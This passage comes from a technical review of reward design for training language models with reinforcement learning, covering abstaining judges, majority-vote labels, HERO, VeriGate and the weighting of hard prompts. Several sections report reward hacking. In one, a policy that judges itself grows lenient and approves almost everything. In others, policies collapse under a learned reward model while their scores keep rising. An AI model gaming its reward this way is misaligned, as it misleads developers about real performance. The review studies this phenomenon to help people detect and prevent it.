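2. Otherwise the software searches the web with the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the judge abstains and flags the case for human review, which the experiments did not include.

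The thresholds again come from a labelled calibration set. The aim is 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted verdicts is below α. When α is 10%, this requires at least 29 accepted verdicts in the calibration set, even if none of them are wrong. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. A stricter version corrects for this search. Average error rates stayed within the limit in all reported tests.

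Searching the web greatly increased coverage. With α = 20%, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from memory, and 82% with the search step. For answers by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, coverage rose only from 22% to 47%. If a policy's answers become harder to judge in the same way during training, a recalibrated judge would abstain more often. With α = 5%, coverage on Natural Questions was at most 1% for every judge.

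The team also repeated the searches about three months later. The search results had changed substantially, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit. This tests the judge under changes in its evidence, but not under changes in the policy.

When a judge grades answers one at a time, a valid limit on its error rate does not ensure a useful reward. Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of right answers and catches 68% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's answers are right. The error rate is 18.5%, and J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.63. Later, 80% of the answers are right, and the judge still recognizes 95% of those but catches only 17% of the wrong ones. The error rate is barely higher, at 20.6%, but J has fallen to 0.12. A limit on errors in pairwise comparisons avoids this problem. Every pair has one better response, so 90%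 accuracy is always 0.8 of the way from chance to perfect.

Of the five graders described so far that can abstain or defer, only Xu and colleagues' preference model has been used to train a policy, and it has no guarantee. The other four have guarantees but were tested only on fixed datasets.

### When the majority answer is the label

Selective labelling has more evidence from training when the policy grades itself by majority vote. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, the majority was wrong much more often on harder problems.

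Training on wrong majority answers can ruin a policy's accuracy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base in which the reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the policy answered almost every problem with "1", which was correct for about 2.4% of them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025 problems, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Its responses came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

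Rewarding the most common answer is especially risky in GRPO when few responses agree, because GRPO gives rarer accepted responses larger advantages. With 16 responses, each one that matches the most common answer gets an advantage of 0.58 when 12 agree and 1.73 when only 4 do, so the least certain label has the largest effect on each response. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards the most common answer only when many responses give it and it is well ahead of the alternatives. Otherwise, it rewards no answer and only penalizes some.

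### True labels for a fifth of the problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, let the software buy the true answer to 20% of the problems during training. Their method, CARE, chooses the problems on which a true label would change the update most. It measures the change as the distance between the two sets of advantages:

gap = √(sum of (true advantage − majority advantage)²)

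Suppose five of eight responses give a wrong answer and the other three agree on the right one. The true label then reverses every advantage, so the gap is 5.66, the largest possible. If only one of the three is right, the gap is 4.88. If none is right, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.83. CARE therefore favours problems that the policy sometimes solves. On a problem it never solves, a true label prevents a bad update but gives the policy no correct response to learn from.

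The gap depends on the true answer, so CARE has to predict it before requesting the label. One small network estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activations, response lengths and the distribution of answers. CARE keeps the majority labels with the highest estimated reliability, which cover 10 to 25% of maths problems. After normalization, it multiplies the advantages on those problems by the estimated reliability. A second network predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest.

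In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues bought labels only for problems with wrong majority answers and kept the majority labels on the others. Training still collapsed when they chose the problems at random, by how varied the answers were, or by how improbable the responses were. Choosing by the true gap largely prevented collapse, so the choice of problems matters. But this method is impractical because calculating the gap requires all the labels.

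The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen3 base models.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True for a random 20%, majority for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True for the 20% with the largest true gap, majority for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE: true for 20%, majority for some, rest dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
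| True for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE did better than choosing by the true gap because it also drops 55 to 70% of the problems. When Wang and colleagues removed the problems with majority labels from the other methods, those methods consistently improved, and CARE beat most of them instead of all of them. Training remained stable in another run that used the true answers to mask every wrong majority label. Dropping unreliable prompts therefore explains much of CARE's advantage, and the targeted labels add to it.

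### A proof for the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proofs instead of bought labels. The policy writes eight responses to a maths problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. One language model translates the problem and the candidate answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second model checks the translation, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If a proof succeeds, the responses with that answer receive a reward of 1. If none does, the answer may be wrong or the proof may be too difficult, so the verifier in effect abstains.

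Lean checks the proof reliably, but the translation can misstate the problem. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the system accepted were right, and it recognized 88.0% of right answers. A 72-billion-parameter AI judge recognized 96.1% of right answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right. Assuming both graded the same answers, the judge accepted about 1.9 times as many wrong ones. The proofs initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, while the judge added 80 seconds. The proofs add less time later in training because the software reuses stored results.

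Chen and colleagues compared several rewards for the case where no proof succeeds. Their own reward, ResZero, slightly penalizes the majority answer and ranks the remaining responses by how many of the other remaining responses give the same answer. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks of maths, code and general ability.

| Reward when no proof succeeds | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
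|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the majority answer anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Give every response zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| *Training on true answers instead* | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Giving every response zero has the same effect as dropping the prompt for that step. ResZero beat this approach by 0.7 to 1.9 points and roughly matched training on true answers.

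These small margins are hard to trust. Rewarding the majority answer whether or not a proof succeeds is the same as ordinary majority voting, which never uses a proof. Yet ordinary majority voting scored 32.6, 30.9 and 41.4, up to 7.3 points more than the first row of the table. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the harm done by unverified majorities, but the two rewards are identical by their own formulas. The gap must come from chance or an implementation detail, either of which could also explain ResZero's lead.

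ResZero also works differently under GRPO than its description suggests. It multiplies the rewards by the majority's share of the responses, to correct more strongly when the policy is more confident. But normalization cancels that share because it is the same for the whole group. Normalization can also turn the slight penalty into a large one. If six responses give the majority answer and the other two agree on a different one, the two get advantages of 1.73 and the six get −0.58, however small the penalty is. On a hard problem where the majority is right but the proof is out of reach, this update makes the right answer less likely.

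## Checkers on easy problems and learned rewards on hard ones: HERO and related experiments

The proofs in JURY-RL provide a reward only when they succeed, and GRPO learns nothing from a checker that rejects every response. In both cases a developer can fall back on a learned grader. The fallback has the most potential use on hard problems, where the checker often rejects every response, but learned graders tend to be least accurate on those problems. It is therefore useful only if the graders' accuracy on problems with known answers carries over to the hard ones.

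### A grader trained only on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They kept the answers and worked solutions for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, which make up a little over half of the set. The hard problems stood in for tasks that people can pose but cannot grade.

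The team trained a policy and three kinds of grader on the easy problems. One kind predicted whether a whole solution was right, another whether each step was right, and the third did both. Unlike a checker, all three can score a response without being given the correct answer.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions scored at most 30.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained only on easy problems, and 31.4% when trained on all five difficulty levels. Reinforcement learning against a step-level grader trained with labels only for easy problems reached 34.0%. An earlier model trained on all levels had scored 33.0%. The last two scores differ by five problems out of 500, so the two models are about equally good, but the 34.0% model was trained without labels for hard problems.

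Sun and colleagues also found that, on all five levels, their method could beat reinforcement learning with a final-answer check. That check used the true answers to the hard problems but gave only one result per response, while the step-level grader gave feedback throughout.

Their explanation is that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a grader's skill transfers to harder problems better than a policy's does. However, the levels of MATH are fairly close together. All the problems come from similar competitions, and many steps in a level 5 solution are ordinary algebra that also appears at level 3. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about problems that require reasoning absent from the grader's training data.

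### A checker and a reward model on the same answers

HERO uses a checker and a reward model on the same problem. Before designing it, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (*Hybrid Reinforcement*, 2025) compared the available graders on 750 responses by three models to 250 maths problems. The test is deliberately hard for checkers because many of the problems have answers in complicated formats that checkers tend to reject. The last column is J, the difference between the first two.

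| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checker in verl, a training library | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify, standalone library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify, version in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
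| AceMath-7B reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The reward model accepts many right answers that the checkers reject, but at the lowest threshold it also accepts 46% of wrong ones. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 82% of the responses accepted at that threshold would be wrong. Even on this test, the best checker has a higher J than the reward model has at any threshold.

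In El Mansouri and colleagues' test, the same reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Here, at threshold 7, it rejects a similar share of right answers but accepts nine times as many wrong ones. The problems here are harder, and the wrong answers are mistakes that models actually made, not altered right answers. Error rates measured on artificial mistakes can therefore make a reward model look much safer than it is.

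### How HERO combines the two scores

HERO first splits a group of responses by the checker's verdict. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each part. With r as a response's score, and the minimum and maximum taken over responses with the same verdict,

rejected response: reward = −α + 2α × (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

accepted response: reward = (1 − β) + 2β × (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

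A small constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.1, rejected responses get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. Tao and colleagues used 0.1 when the training data included problems that were hard to verify, and 0.05 otherwise.

Here is one group of four responses, with invented reward model scores:

| Response | Checker | Reward model score | Advantage, checker only | Advantage, reward model only | HERO reward | HERO advantage |
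|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 9 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.1 | 1.18 |
| B | Accepts | 3 | 1.00 | −0.63 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| C | Rejects | 7 | −1.00 | 0.63 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| D | Rejects | 1 | −1.00 | −1.26 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

The reward model alone would make C more likely and B less likely. Under HERO, both accepted responses still have positive advantages, and the reward model only adjusts the size of those advantages.

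This also limits how far HERO can correct the checker. If C is a right answer in unusual notation, its advantage is still negative, though less negative than D's. Averaging the two rewards would let a high enough score from the reward model override the checker, including when the reward model is wrong. Models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards scored 55.9 to 58.7% on ordinary maths tests, compared with 62.0% for HERO.

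### When the checker rejects every response

The separate ranges offer no protection if all the responses get the same verdict. If the checker rejects all four responses above and α = 0.1, their HERO rewards are 0.1, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.1. GRPO normalizes these to advantages of 1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and −1.26. The reward model alone would give the same advantages, and so would HERO with any other positive α.

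So when the checker rejects every response to a prompt, HERO under standard GRPO trains on the reward model at full strength. This may help if some rejected answers are right, because HERO can then reinforce them. But if all of them are wrong, the policy learns to produce whichever wrong answers the reward model scores higher.

Tao and colleagues checked how well the reward model ranked responses during one training step. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would score a randomly chosen accepted response above a randomly chosen rejected one. The median was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, but for 13.7% of the prompts the probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

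This measurement requires both accepted and rejected responses to the same prompt. It therefore excludes the prompts on which HERO relies entirely on the reward model, and those prompts are probably harder on average.

A developer could limit the reward model's influence by not dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. The advantages would then range from −0.1 to 0.1 in the group with four rejections and from −0.6 to 0.6 in the mixed group.

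### Does GRPO cancel HERO's prompt weight?

HERO also gives each prompt a weight, based on how much the reward model's scores vary between responses:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt, and σ̄ is its running average over prompts. The hyperparameters listed for the experiments are w_min = 0.4, w_max = 3 and k = 6. A prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.7. The weight rises to 2.88 if σ is 0.5 above the average and falls to 0.52 if it is 0.5 below.

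HERO measures how much one reward model's scores vary across several responses, whereas ensemble penalties use the disagreement between several reward models about the same response. If three reward models all give four responses scores of 8, 6, 3 and 1, the scores vary widely between responses, but the models agree completely. That prompt may deserve extra weight because its responses seem to differ in quality.

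But high variation in the scores can also be noise. If eight responses are equally wrong and the reward model still scores them very differently, HERO increases the prompt's weight. Pass-rate filters have the same weakness.

As published, the weight should have no effect under GRPO, because the paper's formula applies it to the rewards before normalization, which cancels it out. It has an effect only if the code multiplies the advantages by it instead. The code may do this, since the paper calls the method "advantage reweighting".

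In an ablation, adding the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on ordinary tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, the set of 250 problems from the grader comparison. The gain on HardVerify-Math is about one standard error for a test of that size, so it could have arisen by chance even if the weight had cancelled out.

### Three training mixtures

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 maths problems: one with answers the checker could verify, one with answers that were hard to verify, and one with half of each. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o compared with a reference. After a short stage of imitation and before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easily checked benchmarks and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

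| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to verify | Checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to verify | Checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
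| Mixed | Checker | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO did best with every training mixture. The paper's main result, HERO's score of 66.3% on hard-to-verify tests, comes from training on easy-to-verify problems. Training on hard-to-verify problems gave only 56.5%. For this policy, the combined reward was most valuable on problems where the checker already worked.

The pattern reversed for a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. With HERO, it scored 34.6% on hard-to-verify tests after training on hard-to-verify problems and 32.6% after training on easy-to-verify problems. The two results don't support a general rule about which problems to include.

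The labels for the training problems also mix difficulty with unreliable checking. Tao and colleagues generated solutions to the problems and ran the checker on the answers. They labeled problems that passed as easy to verify and those that failed as hard to verify. A problem can fail because its answer has an awkward format or because the generated answer was wrong, so the hard-to-verify set may include problems that are just hard to solve.

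HERO's lead is smaller against a better baseline, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judges the answers. With this judge, training on the mixed problems gave 63.3% on the hard-to-verify tests, 0.8 points less than HERO. Training on easy-to-verify problems gave 62.5%, 3.8 points less than HERO. Replacing HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one did not clearly help, since accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the easy-to-verify tests but fell by 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math.

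With the reward model alone, the published scores on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks are the same, to the first decimal place, for hard-to-verify and mixed training. This looks like a mistake, and one row may have been copied from the other.

### The reward model without a checker

Training on the reward model alone eventually failed on the hard-to-verify problems. The average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100. By step 150, the average score was over 40 and accuracy was close to zero. On the mixed problems, accuracy held until about step 100 and then also collapsed.

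On easy-to-verify problems, training with the same reward model did not collapse. Its scores rose more slowly, and accuracy levelled off near 80%. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so hard-to-verify ones are less like its training data.

The table above does not show the collapse. It lists a score of 79.6% on MATH-500 for the policy trained on the hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, which presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Choosing such a checkpoint requires a trusted test, because the reward keeps rising while the policy gets worse.

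### Calibrated Decision Rewards on hard problems

HERO's training problems were hard to check. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) instead selected problems that were hard for the policy but had known answers, which let them compare a learned reward with the answer key on the same prompts.

Their grader is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. It is given two questions about a response, but not the reference answer. The first question is whether the final answer is correct. For this question, the software averages the grader's probabilities over both orders of the options and calibrates them with 1,024 labelled responses from four other models.

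The second question is which step contains the first error. From the probabilities for each step, the software calculates the expected share of the response that comes before the error:

progress = P(no error) + sum over steps k of P(first error at step k) × (k − 1) / n

where n is the number of steps. Suppose a ten-step response fails, and the grader puts 60% on step 6 and 40% on step 9. Its progress is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

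To test whether the grader finds real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the policy restart 800 failed solutions. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the step the grader had flagged, and 6.9% of the time when it restarted just after. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps were therefore often real mistakes.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 1,758 of 5,584 MATH training problems at most three times in eight attempts, and never solved 823 of those. The team trained three policies on these 1,758 problems for 50 steps with Dr. GRPO, changing only the reward. In the table, c is the grader's probability that the answer is correct, and "Level 5" is the hardest part of MATH-500.

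| Reward | Formula | MATH-500 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Learned reward only | c + (1 − c) × 0.5 × progress | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key only | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Both | 1 if correct, otherwise 0.5 × progress | 75.7% | 52.1% |

All three policies improved, but the differences between them are too uncertain to rank the rewards. The policy trained with the combined reward scored 0.4 points higher than the one trained with the answer key (95% interval −1.3 to 2.1), and the one trained with the learned reward scored 1.2 points lower (−2.9 to 0.5). These intervals cover only variation in the test, not variation between training runs, since each reward had a single run with one random seed. Evaluating one checkpoint twice also changed its score by about a point.

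Training was most efficient with the answer key alone as the reward. The model trained this way reached 75.0% after 25 steps, when the models trained with the learned reward alone or with both rewards still scored close to the untrained model. Each step took about 4 minutes with the answer key, 8 with both rewards and 13.5 with the learned reward alone.

On a broader set of problems, the learned reward did as well as the answer key. Training with it for 100 steps on all 5,584 problems gave 76.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.9% for the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards. So the shortfall, if real, is specific to hard problems.

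Both authors work for FuturixAI, the company that built the grader. They published its weights, so others can repeat the experiment. The grader is about 15 times larger than the policy, so the results may reflect a weak model learning from a stronger one. The results do not show how well the method works when the policy is as capable as its grader.

### What overconfidence did to the reward

On the hard problems, the grader assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but 17% were correct. The calibration data covered a mix of difficulties, and the calibration did not carry over to problems where most answers are wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this overconfidence for the weaker result and propose recalibrating the grader with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

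Overconfidence alone may not be the cause, though. If the grader had added 0.11 to every probability, subtracting the group's mean would have removed most of the error. The update depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers to the same problem. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 for the answer key. Dr. GRPO does not rescale the rewards, so the average push towards correct answers is about a third as strong as with the answer key.

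The partial credit for progress accounts for some of the lost gap. Failed attempts had an average progress score of 0.51 in an earlier measurement. If the score was similar during training, the grader's probabilities averaged roughly 0.63 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.42, and the progress term raised the reward more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Recalibration would not restore the full gap either, because the grader accepted only 65% of correct answers at a threshold of 0.5.

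This run showed no sign of reward hacking. The share of wrong answers that the grader judged correct stayed at 9 to 10%, and responses did not get longer. But 50 steps is a short test, and HERO's reward model also looked sound at step 50, before it collapsed.

With both rewards combined, the partial credit stayed small. Between 42% and 51% of groups had no correct answer, and in those groups the progress scores typically produced advantages of around 0.1, compared with about 0.65 for a single correct answer among eight. Standard GRPO would have scaled the advantages in both kinds of group to the same size.

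### VeriGate: a learned reward only when every response fails

VeriGate uses the checker alone when the checker accepts some responses in a group and rejects others. If the checker rejects all of them, VeriGate uses a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. If the checker accepts all of them, the group has no effect on training.

Such groups are common on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned no reward on 41.7% of prompts from MATH and 79.2% of those from the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass of GRPO, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

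For each step, VeriGate adds up the scores of that step and all later steps in the response. It then subtracts the average of these sums over the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage. This is meant to reward a step for what follows from it as well as for its own score.

However, the sums can favour long responses. Suppose one response has two steps scoring 0.9 each, and another has six steps scoring 0.5 each. The sums are 1.8 and 0.9 for the first response, and run from 3.0 down to 0.5 for the second. The first step of the longer, worse response gets an advantage of 1.70, while the first step of the better one gets 0.19. This happens whenever the step scores are all positive, but would not happen if VeriGate averaged the later scores instead of adding them.

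The next table compares versions of the method with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The averages are unweighted means of the published scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Checker, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Checker, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores only when all responses fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every prompt | 21.7% |
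| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to groups where the checker accepted no response made the largest difference. Using them on every prompt cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%, while the restriction kept it at 71.0%.

The benefit over a checker alone is less certain. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20%, but that figure is a mean of relative gains. In absolute terms, VeriGate is 3.0 points ahead of GRPO, and about two thirds of that gain comes from the AMC competition problems. It is only 1.2 points ahead of Dr. GRPO, which uses no process reward model. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain over GRPO is 1.6 points.

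Agrawal and colleagues also trained on only the prompts that still earned no reward after one pass of GRPO. The final answers barely improved with any method. At the end of training, 1.6% of VeriGate's responses were correct, compared with 1.7% for the policy whose reward was the product of step scores. The process reward model used in training scored that policy higher than VeriGate, 0.51 to 0.20. A different process reward model, which neither policy had trained against, scored VeriGate higher, 0.14 to 0.03.

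The second grader's preference suggests that VeriGate exploited the first grader less, and perhaps that its reasoning was better. But two learned graders can share a bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of the reward gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when the responses were rephrased.

VeriGate also uses its process reward model where that model is least accurate. The model's scores matched whether answers were correct fairly well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions got low scores on DAPO-MATH. AI judges have a similar problem. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. Such a fallback is therefore safest when its updates are small, as they were in Agnihotri and Kapoor's combined reward.

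### How large laboratories divide the work

Large laboratories also combine checkers with learned rewards, but in their published recipes they mostly choose the grader by type of task, not by difficulty. They still send a hard maths problem with a known answer to a checker, and an easy writing task to a judge. ByteDance divided tasks similarly in its Pre-PPO training recipe.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, was trained with pass/fail rewards on maths, code and logic puzzles, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). For creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model compared pairs of its own responses using a rubric. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes its successor, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that K3's judge writes a rubric and then ranks the responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

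*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes the same division. Rules or test cases grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, DeepSeek replaced its conventional reward models with the policy, which judges responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to write responses and to judge them, and DeepSeek says this needs few human labels.

DeepSeek also keeps the rewards apart during training by using GRPO to train a separate specialist on each domain's reward. It then trains a single model to imitate the specialists, whereas its previous recipe ended with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. A specialist that learns to exploit the judge in its domain cannot directly affect another specialist's training, although the final model could still learn the exploit by imitation.

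*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, states the rule explicitly. The developers use checkable rewards wherever a program can determine the outcome, and AI judges for qualities such as completeness, clarity and style. Experts wrote the rubrics and compared responses, which gives the developers a standard to check the judges against. They cannot repeat the expert review after every change to a judge's prompt or settings, so they first screen each new version with a less demanding test of how reliably it tells responses apart.

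A policy that judges itself can raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, a risk that a separate grader does not have. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere, 2026) studied this risk. The judge checks each requirement in a prompt separately, and the reward is the share it considers met. The training prompts resembled those in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so the team could measure whether responses actually followed the instructions.

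When the policy judged itself without safeguards, it began to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalizing it for marking failed requirements as met. With a separate judge, the same kind of reward raised the IFEval score by up to 11.1 points.

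It is hard to tell how well the large laboratories control this risk. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers use rubrics or similar criteria, but notes that the companies often document these practices only partly. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that the reports on Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 contain no information on whether the judges' scores are calibrated. Without calibration figures, outsiders cannot compare the judges' reliability on easy and hard prompts.

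## What capability is lost without the hardest prompts

Getting a usable reward on a difficult prompt usually requires extra sampling, a stronger judge or more labelled answers. Dropping the prompt avoids this extra work, but the policy then learns nothing from it. Experimental results differ on how much this matters, partly because "hard" can describe anything from a school problem the policy usually gets wrong to a problem it never solves. Most of the experiments on reasoning used exact checkers, so they measure how useful hard prompts are when their rewards are reliable.

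### The hardest tenth of an easy dataset

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which prompts a developer should label if the budget covers only a tenth of them. They ranked GSM8K problems by the untrained policy's pass rate over five responses per problem, and ran GRPO separately on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth near the median and a random tenth. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

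| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Tenth near the median | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest in the paper's tables is 40.3 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, tracking objects through swaps, the hardest tenth of prompts also gave the largest gains, 13.6 to 32.8 points.

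Pikus and colleagues' explanation is that the policy stops learning from easy problems once it always solves them. When trained on the easiest tenth of problems, Qwen3-4B produced a group with both right and wrong answers in only 3.7% of training steps, compared with 34.1% for the hardest tenth. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker and still produced mixed groups in 21% of steps on the easiest tenth. Its gains hardly depended on which problems it trained on, ranging from 36.5 to 40.3 points.

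The gap between the hardest and easiest tenths overstates how much capability is lost by dropping hard prompts, since few developers would train on the easiest tenth alone. Training on a random tenth, which includes a proportional share of hard problems, scored 1.1 to 4.7 points lower than training on the hardest tenth. Training on the tenth near the median scored a further 2.8 to 10.5 points below the random tenth. This second gap is the closest the experiment comes to measuring the loss, although the median tenth leaves out the easiest problems as well as the hardest.

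The labels were single numbers, so a program can check the model's answer exactly if it finds it. But Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it must have started at 61% or lower, which is surprisingly low for this model on grade-school maths. The model may have solved some of the "hard" problems but answered in a format the checker missed. If so, part of the gain came from learning the format.

The evidence that training on hard problems helps with much harder tests is a gain of one problem over the untrained policy. The team gave Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each of 15 questions from AIME 2025. The untrained policy solved five, the policy trained on the hardest tenth of problems solved six, and the policy trained on problems near the median difficulty solved four.

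### Giving hard prompts more weight

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep all the prompts but give more weight to those with low pass rates. If the checker accepts a share q of a group, a response with reward r gets the advantage

A = w(q) × (r − q)

The push on the policy before weighting is q(1 − q), so the prompt's effective weight is w(q) × q(1 − q).

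| Method | w(q) | Effective weight | At q = 1/16 | At q = 1/2 | Advantage if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | q(1 − q) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1 / √(q(1 − q)) | √(q(1 − q)) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Linear-R | 1 / q | 1 − q | 0.94 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Sqrt-R | 1 / (q√(1 − q)) | √(1 − q) | 0.97 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Plateau-R | 1 / (2q(1 − q)) below q = 1/2, then as GRPO | 0.5 below q = 1/2, then as GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.5 |

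The new weightings helped when the policy started with almost no ability. Qwen2.5-3B, without instruction tuning, initially solved 2.5% of a set of arithmetic puzzles. All methods brought it to about 74% within 200 steps. GRPO then stalled, while the three new weightings continued to about 80%. A variant that gave every prompt the same effective weight also stalled, so giving hard prompts more weight than easy ones seems to matter.

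On GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3%, Plateau-R was slightly better than GRPO. In two other experiments, the policies already solved 30 to 40% of the problems, and the choice of weighting made no clear difference.

Heckel and colleagues also derive which weighting is fastest for a single prompt. In their model, the pass rate q rises at a speed proportional to q(1 − q) × w(q), and the total weight applied during the rise is fixed. GRPO's weighting then needs the fewest updates. But a rare success takes about 1/q responses to find, and if time is measured in responses, the best weighting is Sqrt-R. This fits the experiments, since sampling takes most of the time when successes are rare. The model leaves out how training on one prompt affects the others.

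Part of the gain came from groups in which every response failed. When the team set the advantages for those groups to zero, Plateau-R trained less stably and its final performance was lower, though still above GRPO's. Lowering the probability of wrong responses helps correct ones only if the policy already gives correct responses some probability. If the policy never solves the prompt, every response gets the same negative advantage, and the expected update is zero.

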